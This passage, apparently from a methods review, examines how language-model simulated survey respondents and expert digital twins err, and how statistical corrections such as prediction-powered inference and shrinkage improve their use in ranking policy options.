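Newer models are also sensitive to the order of answer options, as Chen and colleagues found when they reversed the options for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results can shift when a company updates its model, a finding Shor and colleagues attribute to Bisbee's *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. In that influential early study, ChatGPT played people with different backgrounds and rated their feelings towards social and political groups.

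Models may also treat details that researchers vary in an experiment as information about the world. Suppose researchers want to know how the cost of compulsory insurance affects support, so they show some experts a version that costs AI companies 1% of revenue and others a version that costs 10%. The researchers chose both figures, but a model could take the 10% figure as a sign that the insured systems are very dangerous, which might raise its support for insurance. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations between twins and people on questions that varied from one participant to another, and they link this to earlier evidence that models have difficulty treating such variation as arbitrary.

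This sensitivity should affect simulated experts just as much as other personas, because it comes from how the model processes its prompt. An expert's digital twin may have dozens of earlier ratings in its prompt, in any of a vast number of orders. Researchers can run the simulation with the ratings in different random orders, then report the average and spread of the results.

### Knowing too much

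Language models make fewer mistakes than the people they stand in for, a distortion Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. On questions with objectively correct answers, their twins tended to show perfect knowledge when the people did not. The twins also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better product more popular, and the compromise effect, in which people favour the middle option of a range.

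The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whichever option applies if one does nothing, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new version, where they were less humanlike. The probable reason is training leakage, since the model's training data included the classic result but not the new one.

Verasight found a similar difference in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar questions. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected when agents share most of their errors. Simulations can also be inaccurate on much-studied questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the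 winning margin in 14 races. The typical error was 8.3 points for simulated surveys and 6.4 points for polling averages, although 14 races are too few to draw a firm conclusion from a 1.9-point difference.

Experts know more than the public, so a model's excess knowledge should distort simulations of their ratings less, but it could still matter outside an expert's own field. A labour economist may have no informed opinion on the security of AI models and leave the question blank, as the Clark Center's economists sometimes did. A model playing the same economist was trained on a lot of text about computer security and can produce a confident rating with a plausible reason. The panel then appears to have more relevant expertise than it does. Peng and colleagues suggest treating digital twins as well-informed advisers instead of copies of people. That might be a good use of them, but their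 ratings should not count as the views of the experts they were modelled on.

### The model's own opinions

Some errors have a consistent direction, which suggests that the model's own tendencies are affecting its answers. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were more trusting and public-spirited than people's. The twins more often answered that people are fair, and their answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare for all and more support for government regulation of fees and surcharges.

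The twins were also more favourable to technology. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They gave lower creativity ratings to ideas labelled as coming from humans.

Peng and colleagues list the training text, training with human feedback and the developer's standing instructions as possible causes. Training with human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly, which tends to favour agreeable and cautious ones. That tendency would fit their finding that twins matched people less well on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and seemed to choose that answer more often.

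Economic opinions are harder to determine. Gürdal and Torul tested whether models lean towards "Freshwater" economists, who are generally more market-oriented, or "Saltwater" economists, who are generally more open to government intervention. They classified economists affiliated with Chicago or the Hoover Institution as Freshwater and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as Saltwater. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model matched members of these groups than economists based elsewhere, on the same questions.

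| Model | Freshwater | Saltwater |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.78 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.24 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.77 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.61 | 1.33 |

Thirteen of the 15 models matched Freshwater economists significantly more often than economists based elsewhere, which Gürdal and Torul describe as a Freshwater bias. But most models also matched Saltwater economists more often than those elsewhere, and the difference was larger for Freshwater economists in only ten models. Judging by the published standard errors, the gap between Freshwater and Saltwater economists is clearly larger than chance only for Claude. The gap could also reflect how economists use the rating scale, since those who rarely choose "strongly agree" match the models more often, whatever their politics.

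The models' written reasons suggest the opposite lean. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three well-known economists and compared every model's reasoning with the imitations. They selected 346 propositions on which the imitation of John Cochrane, a market-oriented economist at the Hoover Institution, differed by at least two points from that of Daron Acemoglu of MIT. On these, the reasoning of 14 of the 15 models was closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. The comparison depends on how well Claude imitates both men, and the embedding method behind it has the weaknesses described earlier. Together, the two tests do not establish a reliable lean in either direction.

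For AI policy, the obvious worry is that models are biased about AI itself. There seems to be no published comparison of models' and experts' views on regulating AI or the models' own developers. The evidence from Peng and colleagues doesn't show which way such a bias would run, because a model that favours both technology and regulation could lean towards or against licences for AI companies.

Researchers could test for a bias towards AI developers with little effort. They could ask models from several companies to rate the same rule applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in turn, then check whether each model is more lenient towards its own maker. A second test could replace "AI companies" with "chemical companies" and compare the change in the models' ratings with the change in real experts' ratings. A change in the models' ratings alone would not show bias, because experts also have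 good reasons to treat the two industries differently.

### Predicting effects

Simulated respondents seem to do much better at predicting how a change in a message or question affects people's answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate 70 survey experiments, in which different groups of people had seen different messages or versions of a question. The simulations predicted the effects about as well as pooled human forecasts, a demanding comparison because pooling cancels many individual errors. However, the simulations overstated the size of the effects.

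This result is compatible with the poor results on individual answers. Suppose a model rates every version of a policy b points too high. If real support is T₀ for the original version and T₁ for an amended one, the simulated difference is

(T₁ + b) − (T₀ + b) = T₁ − T₀,

so the bias disappears. If the model also exaggerates every effect by the same factor, the sizes are wrong but the order of the amendments is still right. An effect that looks twice as large as it should misleads someone deciding whether an amendment is worth its cost, but not someone choosing the most popular of five amendments.

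When a researcher compares a model's ratings of two policy options, the model's bias cancels only if it is the same for both. That is plausible when comparing compulsory insurance with and without an exemption for small companies. It is much less plausible when comparing insurance with a tax on computing power, since the model may rate one too favourably and the other too critically.

Peng and colleagues note that the Twin-2K-500 twins, when first tested, reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Their own results for the default effect show how much a famous experiment can overstate a model's accuracy. They also asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the average results of five of their experiments, both for humans and for twins. The 95% intervals around these predictions contained the actual human average in all five experiments, but the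 twins' average in only two. People seem to find it harder to anticipate a simulation's errors than other people's answers, so expert judgement alone may not be enough to correct simulated ratings.

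## Correcting simulated ratings with a sample of human ratings

People are poor at guessing where a simulation will go wrong, but researchers can estimate the error from a small set of real ratings. If agents and experts rate the same 20 options, the average difference between their ratings is roughly the agents' error, and researchers can use it to correct the agents' other scores. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the idea to survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s, which combined a human sample with a model's predictions.

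### Better agents or a corrected estimate

Researchers often change the prompt, the model or the temperature until the simulated answers look like human answers, then apply the agents to new questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this the heuristic approach. They contrast it with statistical calibration, which estimates the agents' errors from human answers and removes them from the final figure.

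The heuristic approach can produce better agents, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be accurate on the next question. A good overall match can also hide errors that cancel out across fields, as in the economists' polls, and those errors distort comparisons between kinds of policy. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, but an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

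In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan set out conditions for using model output as data. For forecasting, ruling out training leakage is enough. But when the model replaces a slower measurement, such as a panel of experts rating a policy, researchers can treat its output as real data only if it reproduces that measurement on every item. This assumption is almost impossible to defend for today's models, so the economists recommend collecting the real measurement for a small random sample and using it to correct the model's output for the rest. Random selection also deals with leakage, because the sampled items are no more likely than the others to have been in the training text.

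One study shows how much can go wrong without a sample of human ratings. Five OpenAI models labelled financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts each. The estimated link between the labels and later share returns changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the model and the prompt. A researcher could therefore keep changing the prompt until they got the result they wanted. When a human sample is used to correct the labels, the estimates from every prompt measure the same quantity, so there is less to gain from searching.

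Ludwig and colleagues tested the remedy on bills in the US Congress, whose topics trained readers had already labelled. In each run they used model labels for 5,000 bills and human labels for 250 of them to estimate relationships such as the one between a bill's topic and its sponsor's party. Estimates from the model's labels alone were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased, and more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 human labels gave similar results. But trained readers mostly agree on a bill's topic, while experts agree much less on whether a policy is good.

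Researchers should still improve their prompts, because more accurate agents make the correction more precise. But they need one set of human ratings for improving the prompt and another for the correction. If they rewrite a prompt until the agents match the experts on 20 options, the agents will be more accurate on those 20 than on the rest, and a correction based on the same 20 will be too small. For the same reason, ratings already in a survey-calibrated agent's prompt cannot be used to correct that agent's ratings.

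### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method of this kind is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a list contains 220 policy options. Researchers pick 20 at random for experts to rate from 1 to 5, and agents score all 220. Write Y for the experts' average rating of an option and f for the agents' score. The corrected mean is

(1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

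where j runs over the N = 200 options that only the agents have scored, and i runs over the n = 20 that both have rated. If the agents average 3.6 on the 200 and 3.5 on the 20, and the experts average 3.2 on the 20, the corrected mean is

3.6 + (3.2 − 3.5) = 3.3.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains why the correction removes the agents' bias. The agents' average on the 20 options has the same expected value as their average on the 200, because the options the experts rated were chosen at random. The correction adds one average and subtracts the other, so the bias cancels, even if the agents are wrong by a whole point.

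The experts' own average of 3.2 is also unbiased, so the agents have to earn their place by adding precision. Here their scores suggest that the 20 options in the sample were slightly less popular than the other 200 (3.5 against 3.6), and the formula raises the estimate by that difference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the variance of the corrected mean as approximately

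Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Suppose the experts' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 across options. Suppose also that each agent score equals the experts' average plus a constant bias and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the agents' scores is then 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, and the standard error of the corrected mean is

√(0.25/200 + 0.09/20) = √0.00575 ≈ 0.076.

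The 20 expert ratings alone give a standard error of 0.4/√20 ≈ 0.089. Reaching 0.076 without agents would take expert ratings of 0.16/0.00575 ≈ 28 options, so using the agents reduces the standard error as much as having experts rate about eight more options. The agents' uncorrected mean of 3.6 is probably about 0.3 too high, although its standard error would appear to be only 0.035.

A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the agents' information a weight λ:

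(1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ + λ [(1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ].

A weight of 0 ignores the agents, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In this example, a weight of about 0.58 minimises the variance and gives a corrected mean of 3.26 with a standard error of 0.058. Without the agents, reaching the same precision would take 48 expert ratings instead of 20. The table shows how this number changes when the agents' random error is smaller or larger.

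| Standard deviation of the agents' error | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53 | 73 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 24 |

With a weight of 1, adding agents whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 is as bad as discarding almost half of the experts' ratings. In theory, using the best weight is never worse than using the experts alone, but researchers have to estimate that weight from the same 20 options, so the actual gains will be smaller than the last column suggests.

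### The score of a single option

The method corrects the average rating across the whole list of options, which policymakers rarely want to know. Subtracting 0.3 from every agent score doesn't change the ranking or remove the random error in each score. An option that the agents score at 4.0 becomes 3.7, but the experts' average for it could easily be anywhere from 3.1 to 4.3.

If some experts do rate the option in question, the same formula works with experts in place of options. Suppose 20 randomly chosen members of a 200-person panel rate compulsory insurance, and researchers have digital twins of all 200. The average gap between the 20 experts and their own twins corrects the average of the other 180 twins. The gain depends on how well the twins predict differences between individuals. Wei and Zhu show that when a predictor explains a share R² of the variation and the pool of predictions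 is very large, n human answers are worth about

n / (1 − R²).

If the twins explained between 10% and 49% of the variation, the range the finance chief results suggest, 20 experts from a large enough panel would give an estimate as precise as about 22 to 39 experts would without the twins.

For an option that no expert has rated, Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, propose using the agents' errors on options that experts have rated. In the simplest version, researchers take T rated options and subtract the agents' score from the experts' average for each. They sort these gaps from lowest to highest and add two of them to the agents' score for the new option to get the ends of an interval for the experts' average. For an error rate α, the two gaps are numbers ⌊(T + 1)α/2⌋ and ⌈(T + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉ in the list, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down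 and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With 20 rated options and an error rate of 10%, the lowest and highest gaps set the ends of the interval. If the gaps run from −0.9 to 0.3, a new option that the agents score at 4.0 gets an interval from 3.1 to 4.3. Most options on the list lie within 0.4 points of the average, so an interval 1.2 points wide would separate only the best options from the worst. A 95% interval would be infinitely wide, because its lower end would depend on gap number 0, which doesn't exist. Researchers would need at least 39 rated options to get a finite 95% interval.

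The width reflects real uncertainty, though. Tan and Zrnic tried a fuller version on American survey questions that ask people to rate their warmth towards various groups from 0 to 100, using 33 results from the previous survey to estimate the gaps. Intervals calculated as if the simulated answers were real were narrow and missed the true averages, while the corrected ones contained them about as often as intended. The corrected intervals can also shift to allow for a consistent bias, whereas the earlier method, which limits how many simulated answers count, keeps its interval centred on the simulated average.

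### When the rated options are not a random sample

Everything above depends on how researchers choose the options for experts to rate. A committee might pick the 20 best-known proposals because experts can rate them quickly. The agents have probably read more about these proposals, and might overrate them by only 0.1 points but the rest by 0.3. The formula would give a corrected mean of 3.5 instead of 3.3. The standard error would not reflect this bias, because it measures only the variation among the sampled options.

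Researchers don't have to give every option the same chance of being selected for human rating. For example, they can select a larger share of the contested options if they know each option's probability of selection and weight the results accordingly. If nobody knows how the options were selected, researchers cannot correct the sample.

The method also fails when the new options are of a different kind from the rated ones. A correction learned from labour market policies is little use for licences for AI developers. Tan and Zrnic give more weight to past options that resemble the new one, and they show that the guarantee weakens as the options become less alike. But researchers would usually have to judge the resemblance themselves, and a new type of policy may not closely resemble any policy in existing surveys.

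Even when the human sample is random, a single correction can make estimates for some groups less accurate. Krsteski and colleagues used one adjustment for the whole population to correct a fine-tuned model's estimates of how many calories Americans eat. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The same could happen with policy ratings. If the agents rate licences 0.6 points too high and disclosure rules correctly, subtracting the average error of 0.3 leaves licences 0.3 points too high and disclosure rules 0.3 points too low.

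Separate corrections for each kind of policy would solve this, but each needs its own sample of rated options, and Wei and Zhu warn that corrections from very small samples are unstable. For a fixed budget, the corrections are most precise overall if experts rate more options of the kinds where the agents are least predictable. If the agents' random error is twice as large for licences as for disclosure rules, experts should rate twice as many licences.

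Correction also treats the experts' ratings as the truth, so it inherits any imbalance in who answered the survey, just as survey-calibrated agents do.

### Splitting a small human sample

Krsteski and colleagues tested correction on the diet question and the two opinion questions described earlier, with 100 human answers to each. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value and the change in effective sample size, which is the number of human answers that would give the same precision.

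| How the model simulated people | Error, uncorrected | Error, weight of 1 | Change in effective sample | Error, tuned weight | Change in effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompts | 56% | 11% | −32% | 4% | +3% to +6% |
| Personas from past answers | 51% | 9% | −36% | 5% | +1% to +14% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves | 35% | 7% | −37% | 3% | +1% to +3% |
| Fine-tuned on other surveys | 86% | 19% | −43% | 3% | +1% to +2% |

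The fall in error from 56% to 4% is mostly due to the 100 human answers. The tuned weights averaged 0.15 for the diet question and 0.3 and 0.05 for the two opinion questions. At 0.05, the estimate is almost entirely the average of the human answers. The change in effective sample size is a fairer measure of the models' contribution, and in the best case it rose from 100 to 114. With a weight of 1, the models made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone, as the inaccurate agents did in the invented example.

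The researchers then tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, which need separate data. Error was lowest, at about 1%, when a fifth of the answers went to fine-tuning and the rest to correction. Giving fine-tuning 60% or more raised the error to about 3%, while the gain in effective sample size rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%. They tested this only on the diet question, so the best split for expert ratings could differ. A survey of 51 experts would also provide very little data to divide.

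### Why the gains have been small

Other tests of this kind of correction have also found modest gains. Wei and Zhu applied it to 83 questions on attitudes and health from two large American surveys, using census data on more than three million people. Language models raised the effective sample size by just under 3% on average, while ordinary statistical models trained on survey answers raised it by 7% to 12%. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment on moral dilemmas in which 100,000 simulated decisions raised the effective sample size from 10,000 human decisions to at most 11,275.

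In all these studies, the model had to predict how one person's answer differs from another's, mostly from background facts, which is hard. An R² of 0.1 adds only 11% to the effective sample size. Predicting which policies experts like more than others is easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the average opinion of the Clark Center's economists (an R² of about 0.61). By Wei and Zhu's formula, 20 rated propositions would then give as precise an estimate as about 51 without correction, if the pool of unrated ones were very large. This is probably optimistic for new policies, since the economists' votes were public and the models did worse on contested questions. Still, the result suggests that correction helps more with estimating the average rating of a long list of policies than with estimating public opinion on one question.

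Language models have another advantage for policy options that nobody has rated, since a statistical model would have no answers to learn from. In one of Wei and Zhu's comparisons, on how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model trained on 100 answers reached only 0.33 and needed roughly 1,000 to catch up.

### Learning the correction from many simulated answers

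Prediction-powered inference uses one number per option, so it doesn't account for how much the agents disagree. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) train a small neural network to predict the real human answer to a question from the question's text and all the simulated answers to it. They test it on the Twin-2K-500 questions, a set of American opinion polls, and a set of school mathematics questions.

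The table shows prediction error as a percentage of the uncorrected language model's error, so lower is better. For average answers, the network's input was 50 simulated answers from GPT-4o playing different people. For individual answers, its input was one answer from each of eight models playing the same person, plus a description of that person.

| What the network predicted | No simulated answers | Average of the simulated answers | All simulated answers |
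|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, Twin-2K-500 | 109% | 92% | 56% |
| Average answer, opinion polls | 75% | 57% | 49% |
| Average answer, mathematics | 62% | 50% | 41% |
| Individual answer, Twin-2K-500 | 81% | 77% | 76% |
| Individual answer, opinion polls | 77% | 79% | 73% |
| Individual answer, mathematics | 30% | 32% | 29% |

The simulation contributed almost nothing to the largest reduction, 71% for individual answers in mathematics, since the network achieved 70% without simulated answers. Simulated answers clearly helped with average answers, and using the full set helped more than using only its average, so the pattern of disagreement between personas seems to contain information about what people think.

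This is close to what a policy rater needs, because the network predicted average answers to questions it had not been trained on. But Jiang and Liu chose the test questions at random from the same surveys, so many probably resembled questions in the training data. Even the smallest dataset had 105 questions, 84 of them for training, and few expert surveys cover that many options. The method also gives predictions without confidence intervals, so a policymaker cannot tell from it how far to trust a particular score.

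Another approach weights personas, prompts and models so that their combined answer matches a human benchmark. *Answering the persona, not the person* points out that the combined answer can never lie outside the range of its inputs. If every version of a simulated panel rates licences between 3.4 and 3.9, no set of weights will produce the experts' 3.2. Matching the average also doesn't restore the differences between individuals.

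### Comparing the correction with the human data alone

Corrected ratings should be more accurate than estimates made from the same human data without agents. This is a much harder test than improving on the uncorrected agents. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used 2,598 real respondents to calibrate a simulated panel and 6,077 others to test it, and compared the calibrated panel with estimates made directly from the 2,598.

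In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) had ten personas predict how people in the United Arab Emirates would change their movements as pandemic rules changed. The personas gave the probability of visiting each of six kinds of place, such as shops and workplaces. The researchers fitted a straight line for each kind of place to convert the average probability into the percentage change that Google had recorded from phones. On later dates, this cut the average error from 78.32 to 25.75.

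Most of that fall probably reflects a change of units, because a probability between 0 and 1 is not on the same scale as a percentage change such as −40. A better comparison is with a standard statistical model that used the same policy data without any personas. In a test that covered only ten dates, that model's average error was 32.47. The calibrated simulation did better overall, but only on three of the six kinds of place. Its whole advantage comes from workplaces, where its error was 7.55 and the statistical model's was 70.45. Averaged over the other five, the simulation's error was 29.4 and the statistical model's was 24.9.

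## Using simulated ratings to choose among policy options

A corrected rating is only an estimate of what experts think of an option. To choose a policy, someone has to weigh how well each option would work, what it would cost and whether people want it, then pick a few from a long list. Simulated raters can do part of this work, but picking from the list introduces further errors.

### Scoring combinations of measures

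In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, researchers combined simulated and human judgements in a single score. They studied three harms from generative AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had earlier suggested measures against each harm, including 31 against political manipulation. The researchers gave each set of measures the score

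F = αM − βC + γD,

where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is how much the public wants the measures, and α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. They rescaled the components so that all of them varied by similar amounts.

M comes from ratings by OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model. For each harm, the researchers had three short stories, set in the United States a few years from now, in which the harm occurs. The model rewrote each story as if the measures had become law, then rated the severity of the harm and the number of people affected on scales from 1 to 5. M is the fall in the severity rating (weighted 0.65) plus the fall in the rating for people affected (weighted 0.35), averaged over the three stories. To bring the ratings closer to those of lay people, the researchers had the model play five judges, including a venture capitalist and a concerned citizen, and kept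 the combination of judges that fitted best.

People supplied the other two components. Four of the researchers, with backgrounds in policy, law, journalism and AI, rated the cost of each measure from 1 to 3, and any one of them could rule out a measure as unworkable. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. For D, lay people had rated how much they agreed with each measure (1 to 7) and what priority it deserved (1 to 3), and the researchers multiplied the two averages.

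With 31 measures there are 2³¹ possible sets, or just over two billion. The panel ruled out nine measures, which leaves 2²², or about four million. Scoring them all would still cost far too much, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution. For political manipulation, it works like this:

1. Software draws 201 random sets of measures and scores them.
2. It picks pairs of sets, favouring those with high scores, and usually swaps some of their measures to make two new sets.
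3. It occasionally adds or removes a measure at random.
4. It carries the best three sets over unchanged and repeats the process until the scores stop improving.

Each search cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days. The table shows what the searches chose under different weights, averaged over the three harms.

| Weights (harm, cost, public) | Measures chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in people affected |
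|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |

The top-ranked lists are short largely because of the formula. Costs add up across measures, while the public's ratings are averaged, so each extra measure always raises C but raises D only if it is more popular than the average of those already chosen. M is the only component that rewards a longer list.

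The other striking result is that one measure reduces severity almost three-quarters as much as eleven measures do. For political manipulation, the single measure under equal weights was that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. It is hard to see why this would do so much against propaganda. More likely, stories become milder when the model rewrites them with any sensible law in force. In one original story, a journalist loses her job to AI software. In the version with two new laws, she still seems to be out of her old job, but the newspaper she reads has become warmer and more human. The prompt told the judges to attend to events and not to style, but the model that writes the story also determines what the law achieves. It would help to rewrite each story with an irrelevant law, such as one on fishing quotas, as a placebo and subtract the resulting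 fall in severity.

The researchers state that M measures perceived harm reduction, not actual reduction. Even a perfect simulated rater would therefore predict only how lay people react to a story, and the lay raters hardly agreed with one another (0.07, as noted earlier). The model was also tested on only 18 scenarios, so the correlation of 0.79 for severity has a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.92. More encouragingly, two Claude models gave consistently lower ratings than o3-mini, but their ratings fell by similar amounts, as one would expect if a model's bias mostly cancels when it rates two versions of the same thing.

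Another weakness is that the cost ratings cover only the burden on whoever carries out the measure. "News publishers should fact check all stories" is rated 3, the maximum, but a government mandate for technology companies and publishers to check facts is rated 1, because the companies' expenses aren't counted. The panel also vetoed labels on AI-generated social media posts as technically infeasible, although the public had given them 18.2 out of a possible 21. The four panelists agreed only moderately, so a different panel might have kept the labels.

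Two-thirds of the final policies were unique, so the search found many sets of measures with similar scores, none clearly best. The researchers offer the results as a starting point for deliberation, and the most useful results are probably the measures that keep appearing when the weights change. The data transparency rule appeared in 69% of the final policies on political manipulation, and a rule that publishers disclose their use of AI appeared in 50%. Such measures suit people with different priorities, if the estimates of harm are right.

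### When simulated raters support everything

Simulated ratings can't help anyone choose if they are nearly the same for every option. *Conditional Endorsement* simulated reactions to the national AI strategy that Canada published in June 2026. Its 3,200 agents ran on GPT-5-mini and were built from individual records in an international survey of adult skills, which included education, work, health, trust in other people and use of digital devices. Each agent rated 20 policies on three six-point scales: its support for the policy, how well the policy would improve adults' understanding of AI, and how likely the policy was to benefit the person the agent represented.

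The table shows the share of ratings in the upper half of each scale, for all policies and for five of them.

| Policy | Support | Effectiveness | Personal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 policies | 99.5% | 35.9% | 56.4% |
| Free introductory AI education | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.3% |
| Consumer privacy reform | 100.0% | 10.7% | 98.5% |
| Indigenous leadership in AI | 100.0% | 47.3% | 0.4% |
| AI tools for students after secondary school | 99.9% | 68.5% | 6.7% |
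| Finance for Canadian AI companies | 97.5% | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The least popular policy, on recruiting AI researchers, had 95.3% support. The researchers did not ask Canadians to rate the same policies, so the true figures are unknown, but they cite press coverage of Canadians unhappy with the plan. Support of 99.5% is not believable. One likely cause of such high support is that the agents read each policy as a government announcement, with its aims and sometimes its budget but nothing about what the government would have to give up. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which stated a price for each policy, economists' support varied widely.

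Ratings on the other two scales vary much more, mostly because of what the policies are about. Free classes on AI, unlike finance for companies, teach people about AI. Agents whose personas weren't Indigenous or weren't students rarely expected to benefit from policies for those groups. A careful reader of the policy texts could have predicted these differences. The ratings are therefore useful for checking whom a policy reaches, but they provide little evidence about what Canadians think.

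The differences between personas are more interesting but less certain. Agents whose personas used digital technology a lot at home rated personal benefit in the upper half 63.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for personas who had never used a digital device. Only free introductory education reversed this pattern, with 94.8% for low users and 82.9% for high users. This suggests that most of the strategy might miss the people who most need help with AI, a hypothesis that a real survey could test. But only 48 personas had never used a device, and their descriptions included this explicitly. The researchers warn that the pattern may partly reflect the model's assumptions about such labels.

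Some of the agents' comments are useful even if the agents don't resemble real people. In one simulated conversation, an agent pointed out that payments for attending training might reduce a person's social assistance. A civil servant can check that against the benefit rules. The number of agents who raised the point doesn't matter, so 3,200 agents are probably far more than needed for this purpose.

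The conversations reveal little about disagreement, because it had mostly disappeared before the discussion began. The researchers paired an agent that had rated a policy low on all three scales with one that had rated it high on all three, which was possible for only nine of the 20 policies. In 91.6% of the 1,533 conversations, the second speaker began by explicitly agreeing. The researchers also trained two classifiers to infer ratings from text, and both put every opening turn in the upper half of the support scale, even when the speaker had given the policy a low rating.

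*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents drafted rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The outcomes varied more under this design. Anyone who wants simulated raters to rank policies should probably give them a budget too, or at least a price for each option.

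### Why the top score contains the most error

The option with the highest simulated rating usually got there partly because experts would like it and partly because the agents overrate it. Choosing the highest score therefore favors overrated options, even when the ratings are correct on average.

In the earlier example of 20 rated and 200 unrated options, the experts' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the agents' random error had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the agents' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 200 is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.4 points. Random error accounts for 0.09/0.25 = 36% of the variance in the scores, and therefore for 36% of the top option's lead over the mean, or about 0.5 points. With the corrected mean of 3.3, the top option would score about 4.7,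 but experts would give it about 4.2.

The remedy is to shrink each score towards the mean:

expected expert rating = mean + [Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))] × (score − mean),

where T is the experts' average rating of an option and e is the agents' random error. Here the fraction is 0.64. Researchers can estimate it from the options that both experts and agents have rated, although 20 options give only a rough figure.

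If the agents are equally accurate on all options, shrinking changes the expected ratings but not the order. If they are less accurate on some kinds of policy, the order can change too. Suppose their error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for disclosure rules and 0.6 for licences. A licence that scores 1.2 points above the mean has an expected rating only 0.37 points above it, because its score is multiplied by 0.16/0.52. A disclosure rule that scores 0.8 above the mean is the better choice, with an expected rating 0.51 above it. Without this adjustment, the top of the list will contain too many options of the kinds that the agents rate least accurately. The agents' record with economists suggests that these include contested policies.

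The winner's error grows with the number of options, averaging 0.34 points among 20 options, 0.49 among 200 and 0.62 among 2,000 in this example. The genetic algorithm has the same problem on a larger scale, because it searches for sets of measures that o3-mini scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Rating the finalists again in new runs would remove only the part of the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers.

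The agents are still useful for choosing among options. The option that experts would rate highest is on average 1.1 points above the mean, and the option that the agents rate highest is 0.9 points above it. Choosing the agents' top option therefore achieves 80% of the largest possible gain over a random choice, which would on average score at the mean.

### Screening, piloting and finding disagreements

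The agents do better if they only have to draw up a shortlist. The table continues the example, but now experts rate the agents' top 20 of the 200 options. A random shortlist of 20 would include the experts' favourite 10% of the time.

| Standard deviation of the agents' error | Lead of the top score over the mean | Part of the lead that is error | Approximate chance that the shortlist includes the experts' favourite |
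|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 50% |

The last two rows are approximate because real scores cannot go above 5. Even so, a shortlist from quite inaccurate agents is much better than a random one, and it cuts the experts' work by nine-tenths. The experts' own ratings then decide the winner, so the agents' errors affect only which options the experts see.

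Screening options before experts rate them is the best use of simulated ratings, but it depends on the agents' errors being random. If the agents consistently underrate an unfamiliar kind of policy, no option of that kind will reach the experts. The experts should therefore also rate a few randomly chosen options that the agents rejected. Researchers can use these ratings to estimate how many good options the agents missed. If they record each option's chance of selection, they can also use the ratings for prediction-powered inference.

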